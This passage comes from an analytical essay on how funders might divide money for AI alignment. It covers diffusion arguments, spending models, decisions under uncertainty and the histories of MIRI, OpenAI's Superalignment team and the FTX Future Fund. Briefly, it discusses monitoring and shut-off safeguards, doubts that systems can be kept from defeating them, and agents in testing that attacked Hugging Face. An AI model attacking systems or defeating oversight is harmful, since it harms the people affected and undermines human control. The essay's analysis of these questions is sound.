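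Suppose a research programme brings powerful AI forward by two weeks and the methods needed to make it safe forward by two months. Safety work has gained about six weeks, unless those methods would never work on superintelligent systems, in which case it has only lost two. The spillover argument is therefore strongest for people who already think the research is futile. Everyone else can avoid most of the problem by leaving companies to pay for work that improves their products. Christiano himself warned against treating all progress in RLHF as progress in alignment, and preferred work on cases where people can't judge the output or where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers.

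### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that both MIRI and most alignment researchers misunderstand AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, both of which changed the world. They expect AI to be important too, but they expect its effects to take decades and people to remain in control of it.

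They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the products and adapt to them. In Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, large language models are an invention, and a code editor built on one is a product. Invention can be fast while diffusion stays slow. Before a hospital lets an AI system choose treatments, it has to test the system on its own patients, train staff, satisfy regulators and settle who is liable for mistakes. A better exam score does little to shorten these steps. Factory owners likewise took decades to gain much from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their factories around them.

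If diffusion is slow, society has time to notice problems and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. They think organisations can control advanced AI much as they control other powerful systems, by monitoring it, limiting what it can reach and keeping ways to shut it off. On this view alignment is one safeguard among many, and often not the best one. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or to victims of fraud. An email filter or a bank's fraud check can stop the fraud whether a person or a model wrote the message.

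This is why Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience first, meaning society's ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong and to recover from it. Resilience should appeal to a funder who doesn't understand the alignment problem, because a bank needs better fraud checks whichever theory of alignment is right. They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. They would pay for research on how people, including criminals, use AI, for better records of accidents, and for joint studies by researchers who disagree. They don't ask funders to abandon alignment research, and they think funders can reasonably compromise between the two views.

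They are much less willing to compromise on controls over who may build powerful AI. They argue that such controls are hard to enforce and concentrate the technology in a few places, where one failure could do more damage. They therefore think much of what MIRI wants funders to support would make the world more fragile. The two sides may still agree on some preparations. MIRI argues that an off switch would also help with smaller accidents, such as a swarm of bots spreading false information during a health emergency.

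Calling AI "normal" doesn't mean it is harmless or exempt from regulation. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, notes that the argument doesn't extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since developed the argument. *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025) denies that AI will have sudden effects once it passes a capability threshold. *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025) discusses what they call the production-progress paradox, in which scientists publish far more without making correspondingly faster progress. If they are right, AI systems could produce a flood of alignment papers without bringing a solution much closer. Kapoor later helped run the trial in which Claude wrote two machine learning papers that the original authors rejected. That result fits the argument, though two papers can't establish it.

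### The danger of not waiting for diffusion

The best reply is that a dangerous system may be able to do harm before hospitals and banks adopt it. AI companies often use their own models before anyone else can, and Amodei says models already write most of the code at the major ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better isolation and monitoring would have stopped them, and it might have. But that answer works only while people can build safeguards that the systems can't defeat, which proponents of the oversight-limit view doubt. Resilience also depends on surviving the first serious failure.

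*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, argues that both governance and technical work on alignment are urgent. It also suggests that the original essay is popular largely because people would like it to be true, which may well be right but isn't evidence against the essay.

Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about diffusion if hospitals, banks and power companies handed major decisions to AI systems within a few years of the systems becoming able to make them. ChatGPT's rapid growth doesn't show this, because people can try a free chatbot without reorganising anything. They would be wrong about control if an AI system did grave damage despite competent use of ordinary safeguards. It would count in their favour if, over a long period, models improved quickly, major institutions changed slowly and safeguards held.

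### Dividing money between research and a slowdown

Funders can compare research with policy work by asking how each changes the chance that researchers solve alignment in time. Let *s* be the chance of a slowdown that gives them many more years. Let *a*₁ be their chance of success with those years, and *a*₀ their chance without them. Then:

chance of solving alignment in time = *s* × *a*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *a*₀

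If policy work raises *s* by one percentage point, the total chance rises by one hundredth of the gap between *a*₁ and *a*₀. If research raises both *a*₁ and *a*₀ by one point, the total rises by one point. The table compares the effects of spending the same sum on policy work or research, using invented numbers. In this example, policy work always adds one point to *s*, while the effect of research depends on how hard alignment is.

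| Belief about alignment | Chance without slowdown (*a*₀) | Chance with slowdown (*a*₁) | Gain from policy | Gain from research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly hopeless without more time | 1% | 40% | 0.39 points | 0.1 points |
| Hard but feasible | 30% | 60% | 0.30 points | 1 point |
| Nearly solved | 90% | 95% | 0.05 points | 0.2 points |
| Nearly hopeless even with more time | 1% | 3% | 0.02 points | 0.1 points |

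Policy work does better only in the top row, which is close to MIRI's position. If alignment is nearly solved, neither option adds much, and resilience may be a better use of the money. If alignment is nearly hopeless even with more time, a temporary slowdown achieves very little. Yudkowsky and Soares want people to use the extra time to enhance human intelligence first, then leave alignment to the resulting smarter researchers.

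The calculation of what policy work adds doesn't include the current chance of a slowdown. A donor who thinks a slowdown very unlikely may still have good reason to fund policy work, if the money can noticeably raise that chance. MIRI changed its strategy on this logic, after it came to think that *a*₀ was lower and governments were easier to influence than it had believed.

The value of *s* does matter for choosing between kinds of research. A slow theoretical project might add two points to *a*₁ but nothing to *a*₀, because it can't finish without a slowdown. A quick engineering project might add one point to *a*₀ but nothing to *a*₁, because with more time somebody would do the same work anyway. The slow project then adds 2*s* points and the quick one adds 1 − *s*, so the slow project is better if *s* is above one third. Donors who expect a campaign for a slowdown to succeed should therefore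 put more of their research money into slow theory.

The first grants in either area will probably achieve more than later ones, so a donor who prefers one may still want to fund some of the other. American charities also face legal limits on political work, so a foundation can't freely move its research budget into campaigns.

Some technical research can also make a slowdown more likely. In a note to Bourgon's announcement, one member of MIRI disagreed with the new strategy and wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research, with more of it designed to help regulators. The member argued that governments and AI companies needed strong technical evidence of the danger more than they needed public appeals, and that regulators still lacked reliable ways to measure whether a system was safe. Governments that stopped AI development under a treaty would also need those measurements to decide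 when it was safe to resume.

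## What more money buys when the difficulty is unknown

The comparison between research and policy work used invented figures for how much research raises the chance of solving alignment. Nobody can measure that effect, because nobody knows how much work a solution needs. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute showed that a funder can still estimate what extra money buys by putting rough limits on the difficulty.

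### A model of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt assumed that a problem stays unsolved until total spending reaches some unknown threshold. Some people would give no tenfold range, such as $1 billion to $10 billion, more than about a 30% chance of containing the threshold. He argued that they could, as a reasonable approximation, treat every doubling of spending as equally likely to contain it. The threshold would then be as likely to lie between $1 billion and $2 billion as between $100 billion and $200 billion.

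Let *a* be the smallest amount that might be enough, *b* the largest, and *x* the useful spending so far. Let *p* be the chance that the problem can be solved within that range at all. On a logarithmic scale the range has length ln(*b*/*a*), and useful spending has covered ln(*x*/*a*) of it. So:

chance of success by the time useful spending reaches *x* = *p* × ln(*x*/*a*) ÷ ln(*b*/*a*)

Doubling *x* adds *p* × ln 2 ÷ ln(*b*/*a*), however large *x* already is. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion therefore helps as much as going from $100 billion to $200 billion, and each extra dollar buys less than the one before.

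As an illustration, suppose that *p* is 50%, *a* is $0.1 billion and *b* is $1,000 billion. Funders have spent $5 billion and are about to add $1 billion. These sums are close to the ceiling on all philanthropy for AI safety so far and to Coefficient's planned commitments for 2026, but both of those cover much more than alignment research. The gain depends on how much of the old and new money is useful:

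| Useful share of the past $5 billion | Useful share of the new $1 billion | Gain in the chance of success | Gain if the problem is still unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | All | 1.0 points | 1.3 points |
| One tenth | One tenth | 1.0 points | 1.1 points |
| One tenth | Half | 3.8 points | 4.1 points |
| All | One tenth | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |

The first two rows show the same gain because only the proportional increase matters. Useful spending rises by a fifth whether it goes from $5 billion to $6 billion or from $0.5 billion to $0.6 billion. So evidence that most past money was wasted is not by itself a reason to stop giving. A donor who can do better than past donors has an unusually good opportunity, since useful spending is still small and easy to double. In the bottom row, which is closer to what Wentworth feared, large new sums go mostly to projects that are alignment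 research in name only.

The right-hand column accounts for the failure of past spending to solve the problem. In the top row, $5 billion of useful work had a 21% chance of succeeding, which left a 79% chance that the problem would still be unsolved, and 1.0 ÷ 0.79 is about 1.3. The lack of success also lowers the chance that anyone will ever solve the problem within the range, from 50% to about 37%. Cotton-Barratt makes this adjustment only where people would have recognised a solution. MIRI thinks hardly anyone could recognise one in alignment, and if that is right, the lack of an accepted solution is weaker evidence.

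The estimate is not very sensitive to the upper limit, *b*. Raising *b* a hundredfold, from $100 billion to $10,000 billion, only reduces the gain in the top row from 1.3 points to 0.8. The value of *p* matters far more, because the gain falls tenfold if *p* is 5% instead of 50%. In a later essay, Cotton-Barratt concluded more generally that funders can usually estimate roughly how tractable a problem is, unless it may be impossible or is certain not to be solved soon.

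### Where the model breaks

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that very large differences in tractability require an unusually easy problem, a sharp departure from logarithmic returns, or a problem that nobody has a feasible plan for attacking. People who hold the missing-theory view think alignment is currently a problem of the third kind.

In the model, this could mean that useful spending is still below *a*. If only 1% of past and new money is useful, $1 billion raises useful spending from $0.05 billion to $0.06 billion, and the chance of success stays at zero. If 10% of the new money is useful instead, the total reaches $0.15 billion and the chance rises to 2.2%. A funder in this position should judge the programme as a whole, because any single grant may look worthless even when the programme isn't.

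A solution might require both a discovery of unknown difficulty and a large amount of predictable work, such as retraining and testing every major model. If the predictable work costs $20 billion, spending less than that has no chance of success. Dividing the problem into smaller questions doesn't necessarily help a funder estimate the cost, because nearly all the difficulty may lie in one of them. Researchers could then answer nine questions out of ten and still have most of the work left.

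The gain from extra money also depends on how much everyone will have spent on alignment before dangerous systems arrive. If other funders raise useful spending to $50 billion by then, an extra $1 billion adds only about 0.1 points. Forecasts of new AI money are therefore a reason to expect less from each dollar, provided the new donors choose useful research and the money arrives in time. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) preferred earlier work, other things being equal, partly because more people will probably work on such risks later.

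The model leaves out any harm from the research. If the research also advances AI capabilities enough, extra spending could lower the chance of a good outcome, and a funder who knows only rough limits on the difficulty can't tell whether it will.

Some evidence suggests that whole research fields behave roughly as the model predicts. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that scientific fields made first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while their resources grew exponentially, as they would if returns were logarithmic. But Cotton-Barratt also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who found that the number of first-rate contributors grows with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in young fields, where returns fall off more slowly. Alignment is a young field, so money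 may do more than the logarithmic model suggests, though the number of first-rate contributors is only a rough measure of progress.

### Dividing money between rival views

A funder who doesn't know which view of alignment is right can use the same model. Suppose the iteration view has a 60% chance of being right, the oversight-limit view 30% and the missing-theory view 10% (these probabilities are invented). Assume also that research helps only if the view behind it is right, and that *p*, *a* and *b* are the same for each.

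An extra dollar for one view then adds an amount proportional to the probability of that view divided by the useful money already spent on it. The funder should move money towards views with a higher ratio until all the ratios are equal. Total spending should therefore be in proportion to the views' probabilities, with 60% on the first, 30% on the second and 10% on the third. Cotton-Barratt conjectured a similar rule for problems whose benefits are known but whose difficulty isn't, which is that people should work on all of them at once, with resources in proportion to the benefits.

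With $6 billion of useful spending in total, and the earlier values of *p*, *a* and *b*, the results are:

| Division between the three views | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| Everything on the right view, if the funder knew it | 22.2% |
| 60%, 30% and 10% | 17.4% |
| One third each | 16.3% |
| 90%, 5% and 5% | 15.4% |
| Everything on the most likely view | 13.3% |

Splitting the money equally does almost as well as the best split, so the funder doesn't need precise probabilities. Spending it all on the likeliest option does much worse.

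The rule applies to all the money ever spent on each view, by anyone. Suppose funders have already usefully spent $4.5 billion on the iteration view, $0.4 billion on the oversight-limit view and $0.1 billion on the missing-theory view. A donor with a new $1 billion should then give about $725 million to the oversight-limit view, $275 million to the missing-theory view and nothing to the iteration view, even though the donor thinks the iteration view is probably right.

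A small budget is better concentrated on fewer views. If the whole field had only $0.2 billion, dividing it in proportion to the probabilities would leave the two less likely views below the $0.1 billion minimum needed to achieve anything. Spending it all on the most likely view would give nearly four times the chance of success that the proportional division would. More concentration is also better if returns grow with the square root of spending, because the best shares are then proportional to the squares of the probabilities, which gives 78%, 20% and 2%.

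Some research would help under more than one view, so the assumption that research helps under only one is too strict. Good tests of whether a model is hiding its goals, for example, would be useful under at least two of the three. The division matters less for such research, and a funder has good reason to pay for it first.

### What it is worth to know which view is right

A funder who knew the right view would put all the money there. A funder who doesn't know has to divide it, which lowers the chance of success from 22.2% to 17.4% in the example. The size of this loss depends on a quantity called entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are:

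*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ × ln *p*ᵢ

A view with probability *p*ᵢ gets that share of the budget, so its place on the logarithmic scale is ln(1/*p*ᵢ) lower than if it got the whole budget. The average loss is *H*. Multiplying the budget by *m* raises every view's place by ln *m*, so making up the average loss takes a budget e^*H* times as large. For probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, *H* is about 0.90, so knowing which view is right would be worth as much as having about 2.5 times the money.

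No study will provide that certainty. If a study names the right view 70% of the time and each wrong view 15% of the time, the same kind of calculation makes it worth as much as a budget about 25% larger. If it is right only 40% of the time, when a random guess would be right a third of the time, it is worth less than 1% of the budget. This gives some support to both sides of the argument over prioritisation research. Even fairly unreliable advice would justify spending far more than the guessed 0.1% of alignment funding, but advice that mostly repeats its author's opinion is nearly worthless. A study can also improve only the use of money that funders haven't yet committed.

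The right view may be one that nobody has thought of. If there is a 20% chance of this, the best way to divide the budget among the three listed views stays the same, but the chance of success falls from 17.4% to 13.9%. A larger budget doesn't help if all three are wrong. To match someone who knew the right view, even one that nobody else had thought of, the funder would now need nearly seven times the money. A more realistic response is to pay a few people to look for views the field has missed, though nobody can say how much they are likely to find per dollar.

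### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

The logarithmic model relates spending to the chance of success, but it doesn't show how much society should pay to raise that chance. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) started from the value of a life, which American agencies put at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year of American GDP per person. His estimate covers all work to prevent extinction from AI, including protection against people who might use AI to design a virus, so it isn't a budget for alignment research.

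Jones assumes that AI might cause extinction once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and that people can lower the risk by giving up some consumption until then. With spending *X* measured in years of GDP, his formula comes to:

remaining risk = δ × (1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^*X*)

Here δ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that one year's entire GDP would remove. Jones set δ at 1% and both φ and ξ at one half. A whole year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He assumed these values, since nobody has measured how well such spending works, and then tried others:

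| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Remaining risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |

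He also ran ten million simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations, but zero in a third, where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. None of these estimates includes the welfare of future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue similarly that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks. In January 2026 Jones said the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026).

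Jones's percentages are hard to reconcile with the value he places on a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs nearly 1.6 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. His formula seems to compare the value of a lifetime with one year's lost consumption, even though the spending lasts ten years. If all ten years of cost are counted, the best amount to spend in his baseline is zero, and it stays zero until the risk without spending exceeds roughly 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, one of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. Large budgets may therefore still be justified, but his published percentages are not a sound target.

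A simpler calculation is easier to trust. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so $1 billion is well spent if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least one in 3.4 million. On Jones's baseline assumptions, the first $1 billion lowers that chance by only about one in nine million, which is too little to justify the spending. In the logarithmic example, $1 billion adds one percentage point to the chance of solving alignment. If a solution would remove a 1% risk of extinction, the $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by about one in 10,000, and the benefit is over 300 times the cost.

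The two answers differ by a factor of nearly 900, and neither is based on a measurement. Jones assumes that the first dollars do hardly more than later ones, while in the logarithmic model they do far more. In slides from August 2025, he called spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of American GDP, straightforward to justify. It would pay for itself if it cut the risk from 1% to 0.997%. Even for a reduction that small, someone still has to find work on which $100 billion would have that effect.

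Both economists who commented on the paper raised this difficulty. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York questioned whether anyone could separate spending on safety from decisions about how fast to develop AI, since most proposals for reducing the risk affect both. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compared AI with asteroids, where governments know much better what their money would buy because NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid in a 2022 test. Even so, she roughly calculates that American spending on asteroid defence implies a value of only about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's ten-year horizon implies. She suggests that the public may find small risks hard to judge, and that countries may leave the cost to others. Governments may therefore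 never spend as much as Jones's calculation would justify, so private donors may matter more than it suggests.

### Deciding without defensible probabilities

All of these calculations need probabilities, but researchers may disagree so deeply about alignment that no set of probabilities is defensible. This is called deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on the possible outcomes, on a model or on the probabilities. Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to make decisions under deep uncertainty.

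In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished between two kinds of ignorance about the consequences of an action. She called one of them simple cluelessness. A grant, for example, changes where people live, whom they meet and eventually which children are born. These effects may be enormous, but a funder has no reason to think they favour making the grant over refusing it. Greaves argued that such effects cancel out in expectation, so the funder can ignore them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes this distinction and argues that the problem is worse than she believes.

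In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. A better training method might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also attract investment that makes dangerous systems arrive sooner. A funder can't assume that these effects cancel, because they have different causes and may differ greatly in size. Greaves's distinction mainly helps a funder decide what to investigate. Looking into unforeseeable effects is pointless, but finding out whether a particular method speeds up AI could change the decision. The distinction doesn't settle what to do if the funder is just as unsure after investigating.

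In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) considered the maximality rule, which applies when the evidence allows more than one set of probabilities. Under this rule, an option is unacceptable only if some other option has a higher expected value on every set the evidence allows. Suppose that a grant lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point on some reasonable probabilities and raises it by half a point on others. The funder may then make the grant or refuse it.

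The rule takes our ignorance into account, but in hard cases it rules out very little. Mogensen used it to question whether donors who want to do the most good must prefer charities that distribute anti-malarial bed nets to one that grants wishes to sick children, since nobody can weigh the long-run effects of either. It also allows choices that no single set of probabilities would support. Suppose that theory scores 10 under one set and 0 under another, experiments score 0 and 10, and a mixture scores 4 under both. The rule allows the mixture, although under each set either theory or experiments would be better. Mogensen counts this as a fault, but a cautious funder may welcome it. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that the answer can depend on exactly which extreme probabilities count as reasonable, and nobody can say precisely which ones do.

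A funder could simply act on a best guess, though *Should you go with your best guess* argues that rationality doesn't require people to have one, and that many projects may be neither good nor bad nor neutral in expectation for the distant future. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) instead treats the problem as one of fragile probabilities, which might change a great deal with more evidence or thought. This is more useful to a funder, because somebody whose estimate would move from 60% to 20% after a month's study should usually pay for the study before making a large grant, and can still act on the estimate if there is no time. The weakness of this approach is that people may not know how fragile their estimates are, especially if all their advisers hold the same view.

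Planners who use robust decision-making look for an option that does acceptably well in many different scenarios, rather than the best option for the most likely one. One strict version, which Lashkari suggested as an alternative to Jones's approach, is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. In the example with three views and $6 billion, that means dividing the money equally, which gives a 16.3% chance of success whichever view is right. This is useful for a funder who can't defend any probabilities, because even if the probabilities were 60%, 30% and 10%, the chance of success would be only about one percentage point lower than with the best division.

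Robust rules depend heavily on which scenarios the funder includes. If money were only a third as effective under the missing-theory view as under the other two, the worst-case rule would give that view nearly nine tenths of the budget, even if hardly anyone believed it. Adding a scenario in which alignment is impossible makes the worst case zero for every way of dividing the budget, so the rule can't be used to choose among them. Adding one in which research does harm could mean spending nothing.

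Some planners therefore compare each result with the best possible result in the same scenario and try to keep the largest shortfall small. This rule allocates only about 9% of the money to the less tractable view, because neglecting it would lose little. Two rules meant to be cautious can differ almost tenfold on the same grant, so a funder has to decide which kind of mistake matters more.

Equal division also depends on how the options are listed. Greaves illustrates this with the example of a book of unknown colour. Someone who treats "red" and "not red" as equally likely gives red a chance of one half, while someone who lists ten colours gives it a tenth. Similarly, a funder who divides money equally between "technical problem" and "institutional problem" gives institutions half, but if the funder lists three technical views separately, institutions get a quarter. Only the list has changed,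 so funders who divide money equally should be able to explain their choice of entries.

### Keeping options open

If a funder expects to learn more, it may be best to avoid commitments that are hard to change. Suppose the funder in the same example spends $3 billion now in the proportions 60%, 30% and 10%, keeps $3 billion, and then learns which view is right. Putting the rest on that view gives a 20.5% chance of success, compared with 17.4% for dividing everything at the start. Holding back half the money gives nearly two thirds of the benefit of knowing the answer from the start.

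If funders learn nothing useful before it is too late to spend the rest, the chance falls to 13.6%. The possible loss is slightly larger than the possible gain, so if these are the only two outcomes, waiting is worthwhile only when the chance of learning the answer in time is above about 55%. Much of what funders learn comes from the research itself, so holding money back can delay the knowledge they are waiting for.

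Funders can keep some flexibility without leaving money unspent by paying for computing power, general tests and researchers willing to change direction, and by making later funding depend on results, as Coefficient did with part of its grant to Resolution. But flexible funding can be bad for work that needs years of steady support. A theorist who has to show progress every twelve months may choose an easier problem, and good people may refuse jobs that could end at the next review.

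The argument for keeping options open is usually stronger for AI development than for research grants. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if its harm is irreversible. A failed research grant mostly wastes money and some researchers' time, and a funder can absorb that loss on many projects. The risk is greater for a grant that would spread a method AI companies can use to build more powerful systems, because nobody can withdraw the method once it is public.

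## What earlier large bets on alignment produced

Holding money back is worthwhile only if funders learn something before it is too late to spend the rest. Several past bets rested on clear assumptions about the alignment problem, and their histories show how long people took to doubt those assumptions and what the money bought in the meantime. Some bets failed after a reasonable trial, which was useful to later funders, while others ended before anyone found out whether the idea was any good.

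### A mathematical theory of reliable agents

MIRI turned to formal mathematics in 2013. It assumed that people could not safely build a very capable AI system until they had a satisfactory account of how such a system should reason and make decisions. The main task in *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* is to design an agent that reliably pursues its objectives, even in situations its programmers never imagined. The agenda lists this as one of three challenges, and as the one with the most questions that researchers could already work on. So MIRI, too, seems to have chosen its starting point partly because it was more tractable.

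One question was what probability to give a mathematical claim that would take far too long to check, such as the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't help, because it assumes a reasoner knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs. Other questions were how an agent should decide when others can predict its choice, and how it could trust a more powerful successor whose reasoning it can't reproduce.

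Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety research, assessed this programme in 2017. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for it, and had settled for the simple argument that people who don't understand what they are building will make mistakes, and that even a small mistake in a powerful AI system could be catastrophic. Dewey agreed with much of this but doubted that the theory would apply to the systems people would actually build. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone fix a real AI system.

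Dewey thought a mature version of the theory would have about a 20% chance of helping significantly if researchers did little other alignment work. He lowered this to about 10% because he expected other work to succeed, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. Outside experts had also been unenthusiastic. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and tentatively concluded that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work. Dewey counted this lack of support as evidence against the programme. His best reason for discounting it was that few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, even though he considered it a real advance in philosophy. But he had no comparable grounds for thinking that the AI researchers were wrong.

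He still wanted to fund some of this research, because hardly anyone else would pay for it and he wanted enough of it to continue for people to find out whether it applied to advanced AI. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that. A few months later, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017).

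MIRI was already changing direction by then. According to its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), its senior staff had come to expect human-level AI sooner than before, and they began a second, mostly unpublished programme. They hoped to find a practical way of building AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which developers train neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. His judgement did not cover the older mathematical questions, which MIRI continued to work on.

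MIRI expected to spend just over $7.4 million on all its activities in 2020, and had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Some of the researchers left, some tried to rescue parts of the research programme, and others looked for new ideas. MIRI has since made policy its priority. At the end of 2024, it projected reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years, but did not know how many of the funders who backed its research in 2019 would pay for the new work.

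MIRI's 2017 programme failed, and mainly MIRI could learn from the failure. Soares was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. A funder might hire different people if the execution was poor, allow more time if the subject was difficult and stop if the theory was flawed. Outsiders can't work out which was the cause, because most of the research stayed private.

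Dewey doubted that advanced AI would look the way the older programme expected, and events have supported him. Today's leading systems are trained neural networks that nobody designed from principles of ideal reasoning. This doesn't refute the missing-theory view, because its supporters can reply that developers went ahead without the theory and that the danger is still there.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

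In spring 2017, Open Philanthropy made a much larger bet on a different theory of what mattered. OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed $30 million in general support over three years (*OpenAI General Support*, 2017). Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with another board member.

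Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, and it described most of OpenAI's work at the time as advancing AI. It assumed that if AI transformed society within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It also disclosed that two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

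Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that the money mattered little to OpenAI and that the main benefit was an endorsement from a funder known for its concern about AI risk.

Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would become important. It is much harder to establish whether the board seat changed anything. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reread some of the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky said Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. The commenter was sure OpenAI would have existed without the grant, and thought it would most likely have had to raise more money a little sooner than it did in 2019.

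Another participant disagreed about the money and compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose that each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract a large investor. The effect of $30 million then depends on how much other money OpenAI could use:

| Other money available | Chance of success without the grant | Chance with the grant |
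| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 26% |
| $100 million | 63% | 73% |
| $1 billion | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The commenter replied that OpenAI's first backers had pledged up to $1 billion, which OpenAI should have been able to draw on. If so, the grant probably did little to speed up AI. But pledged money is worth less than cash in hand, so the middle row may be closer to OpenAI's real position.

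Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a more thorough one after three years to assess whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did. That was the right question, but nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done with a different board member. Later events suggest that a board seat carries less power than it appears to. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left, the board dismissed Altman but had to take him back within days.

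Despite the grant, neither Tuna and Moskovitz nor their foundation owns a stake in OpenAI, according to Forbes India. Moskovitz did invest in Anthropic in 2021, and that stake was worth an estimated $500 million by November 2025. The couple have moved it into a nonprofit vehicle so that any large return can pay for more philanthropy.

### Promises that disappeared

OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team assumed it could build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and then use many copies of it to align much stronger systems.

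OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its 2023 computing power was smaller than it sounded, because the company was sure to buy far more. If its supply grew 4.2-fold a year, about the rate at which the largest training runs had been growing, it would be 311 times as large after four years, and the promised amount would be about 0.06% of the total.

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, ten months after the team's launch, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and former employees told reporters that OpenAI had never provided the promised share of it. Some of the remaining researchers moved to other teams at OpenAI, and Leike joined Anthropic to work on similar problems.

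The team had published early experiments in which a small model supervised a larger one, but it had hardly begun to test its main idea. The Anthropic experiment on ten known failures suggests that part of the plan is feasible with newer models. The team's end is therefore weak evidence about whether automated alignment research can work, and stronger evidence of the risk of relying on a company to reserve chips for safety work when it has profitable uses for them.

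Philanthropic funding can end just as quickly. The FTX Future Fund, funded by the founders of the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, made $18.7 million in named grants for AI safety between February and August 2022, and its total for the field may have been about $32 million. Redwood Research received $6.6 million of this in July, and the exchange collapsed in November.

The fund had made the field look much richer than it was. People left paid jobs to start AI safety organisations, and a few months later they were competing for roughly as much money as had been available before the fund existed. Someone who remembers the episode has guessed that hundreds of people may have made career decisions they came to regret, though nobody has counted. With more applicants and no more money, funders could be choosier, so good projects could fail to get grants in 2023 for reasons unrelated to their merits.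 A guaranteed minimum, like the one in Coefficient's grant to Resolution, limits this kind of damage.

### Reading a model's features

From 2023 much of the effort in mechanistic interpretability went into sparse autoencoders. Researchers had long found that single units inside a neural network respond to several unrelated things. They suspected that a model represents many more concepts than it has units by storing each concept as a pattern spread across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these patterns. If *x* is the list of numbers that records the model's activity at one point, then in its simplest form:

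features: *f* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*)

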